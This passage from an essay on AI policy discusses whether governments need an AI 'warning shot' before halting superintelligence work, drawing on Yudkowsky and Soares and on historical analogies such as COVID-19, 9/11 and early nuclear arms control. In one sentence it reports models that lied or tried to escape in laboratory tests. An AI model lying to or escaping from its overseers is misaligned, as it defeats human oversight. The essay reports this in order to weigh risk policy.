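Inspectors could check AI programs, which nobody did for biological weapons programs in the 1970s. Tan suggests monitoring computing hardware and requiring independent safety audits. He expects this to calm a race as long as it shows that neither side is close to finishing. Near the end, inspections could backfire, because a country that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. He would therefore combine inspections with an agreement to share the prize.

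### Whether slowing down needs a warning shot

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence without waiting for an accident to persuade them, partly because the warning may never be clear. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, and that a superintelligence would leave nobody a second chance. A survivable disaster would therefore have to come from a weaker system, and people could blame it on something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Anthropic made much the same argument about cyberattacks after hackers misused Claude in 2025.

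If Anyone Builds It also expresses doubt that people respond sensibly to shocks. It argues that even a small chance that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory should have been enough to end the most dangerous research on viruses. Governments did not end it, and the subject became more political. The example is a good one, but nobody could establish the cause of the pandemic, whereas OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in within ten days.

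In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the reaction to earlier signs of trouble, such as models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, as "a collective shrug." It would be unfair to say the same of 2026, because companies and Congress did respond to the break-in. But their response was limited enough that Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably say they were closer to the truth than the people who expected one real incident to change everything.

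Yudkowsky and Soares do accept that a shock can produce a drastic response, even an illogical one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which terrorists had planned mainly from Afghanistan, the United States also overthrew the government of Iraq. Some officials had already wanted to do that and used the attacks as an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people in several governments had prepared for it. Stewart McClure similarly used the Sputnik launch to promote his education bill on the day it happened. But people who want to race can prepare too, and the Trump administration already has a plan called *Winning the Race*.

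AI could also slow down without any disaster. Job losses could turn voters against it, or the people in charge could come to believe that it threatens their own lives. Few accidents in other industries ever threatened the people in charge. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a technical advance might frighten people by itself if it led AI systems to act on their own initiative. The November ballot measures against data centers, which had little to do with accidents, could slow AI down too.

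But understanding a danger doesn't always lead to an agreement. After 1945, nobody needed a nuclear accident to know what atomic bombs could do. Governments discussed placing them under international control within months of Hiroshima, but *Are you really in a race?* notes that the proposals failed because the United States was not interested enough and Stalin was too suspicious. The campaign that followed Castle Bravo made much smaller demands and achieved more.
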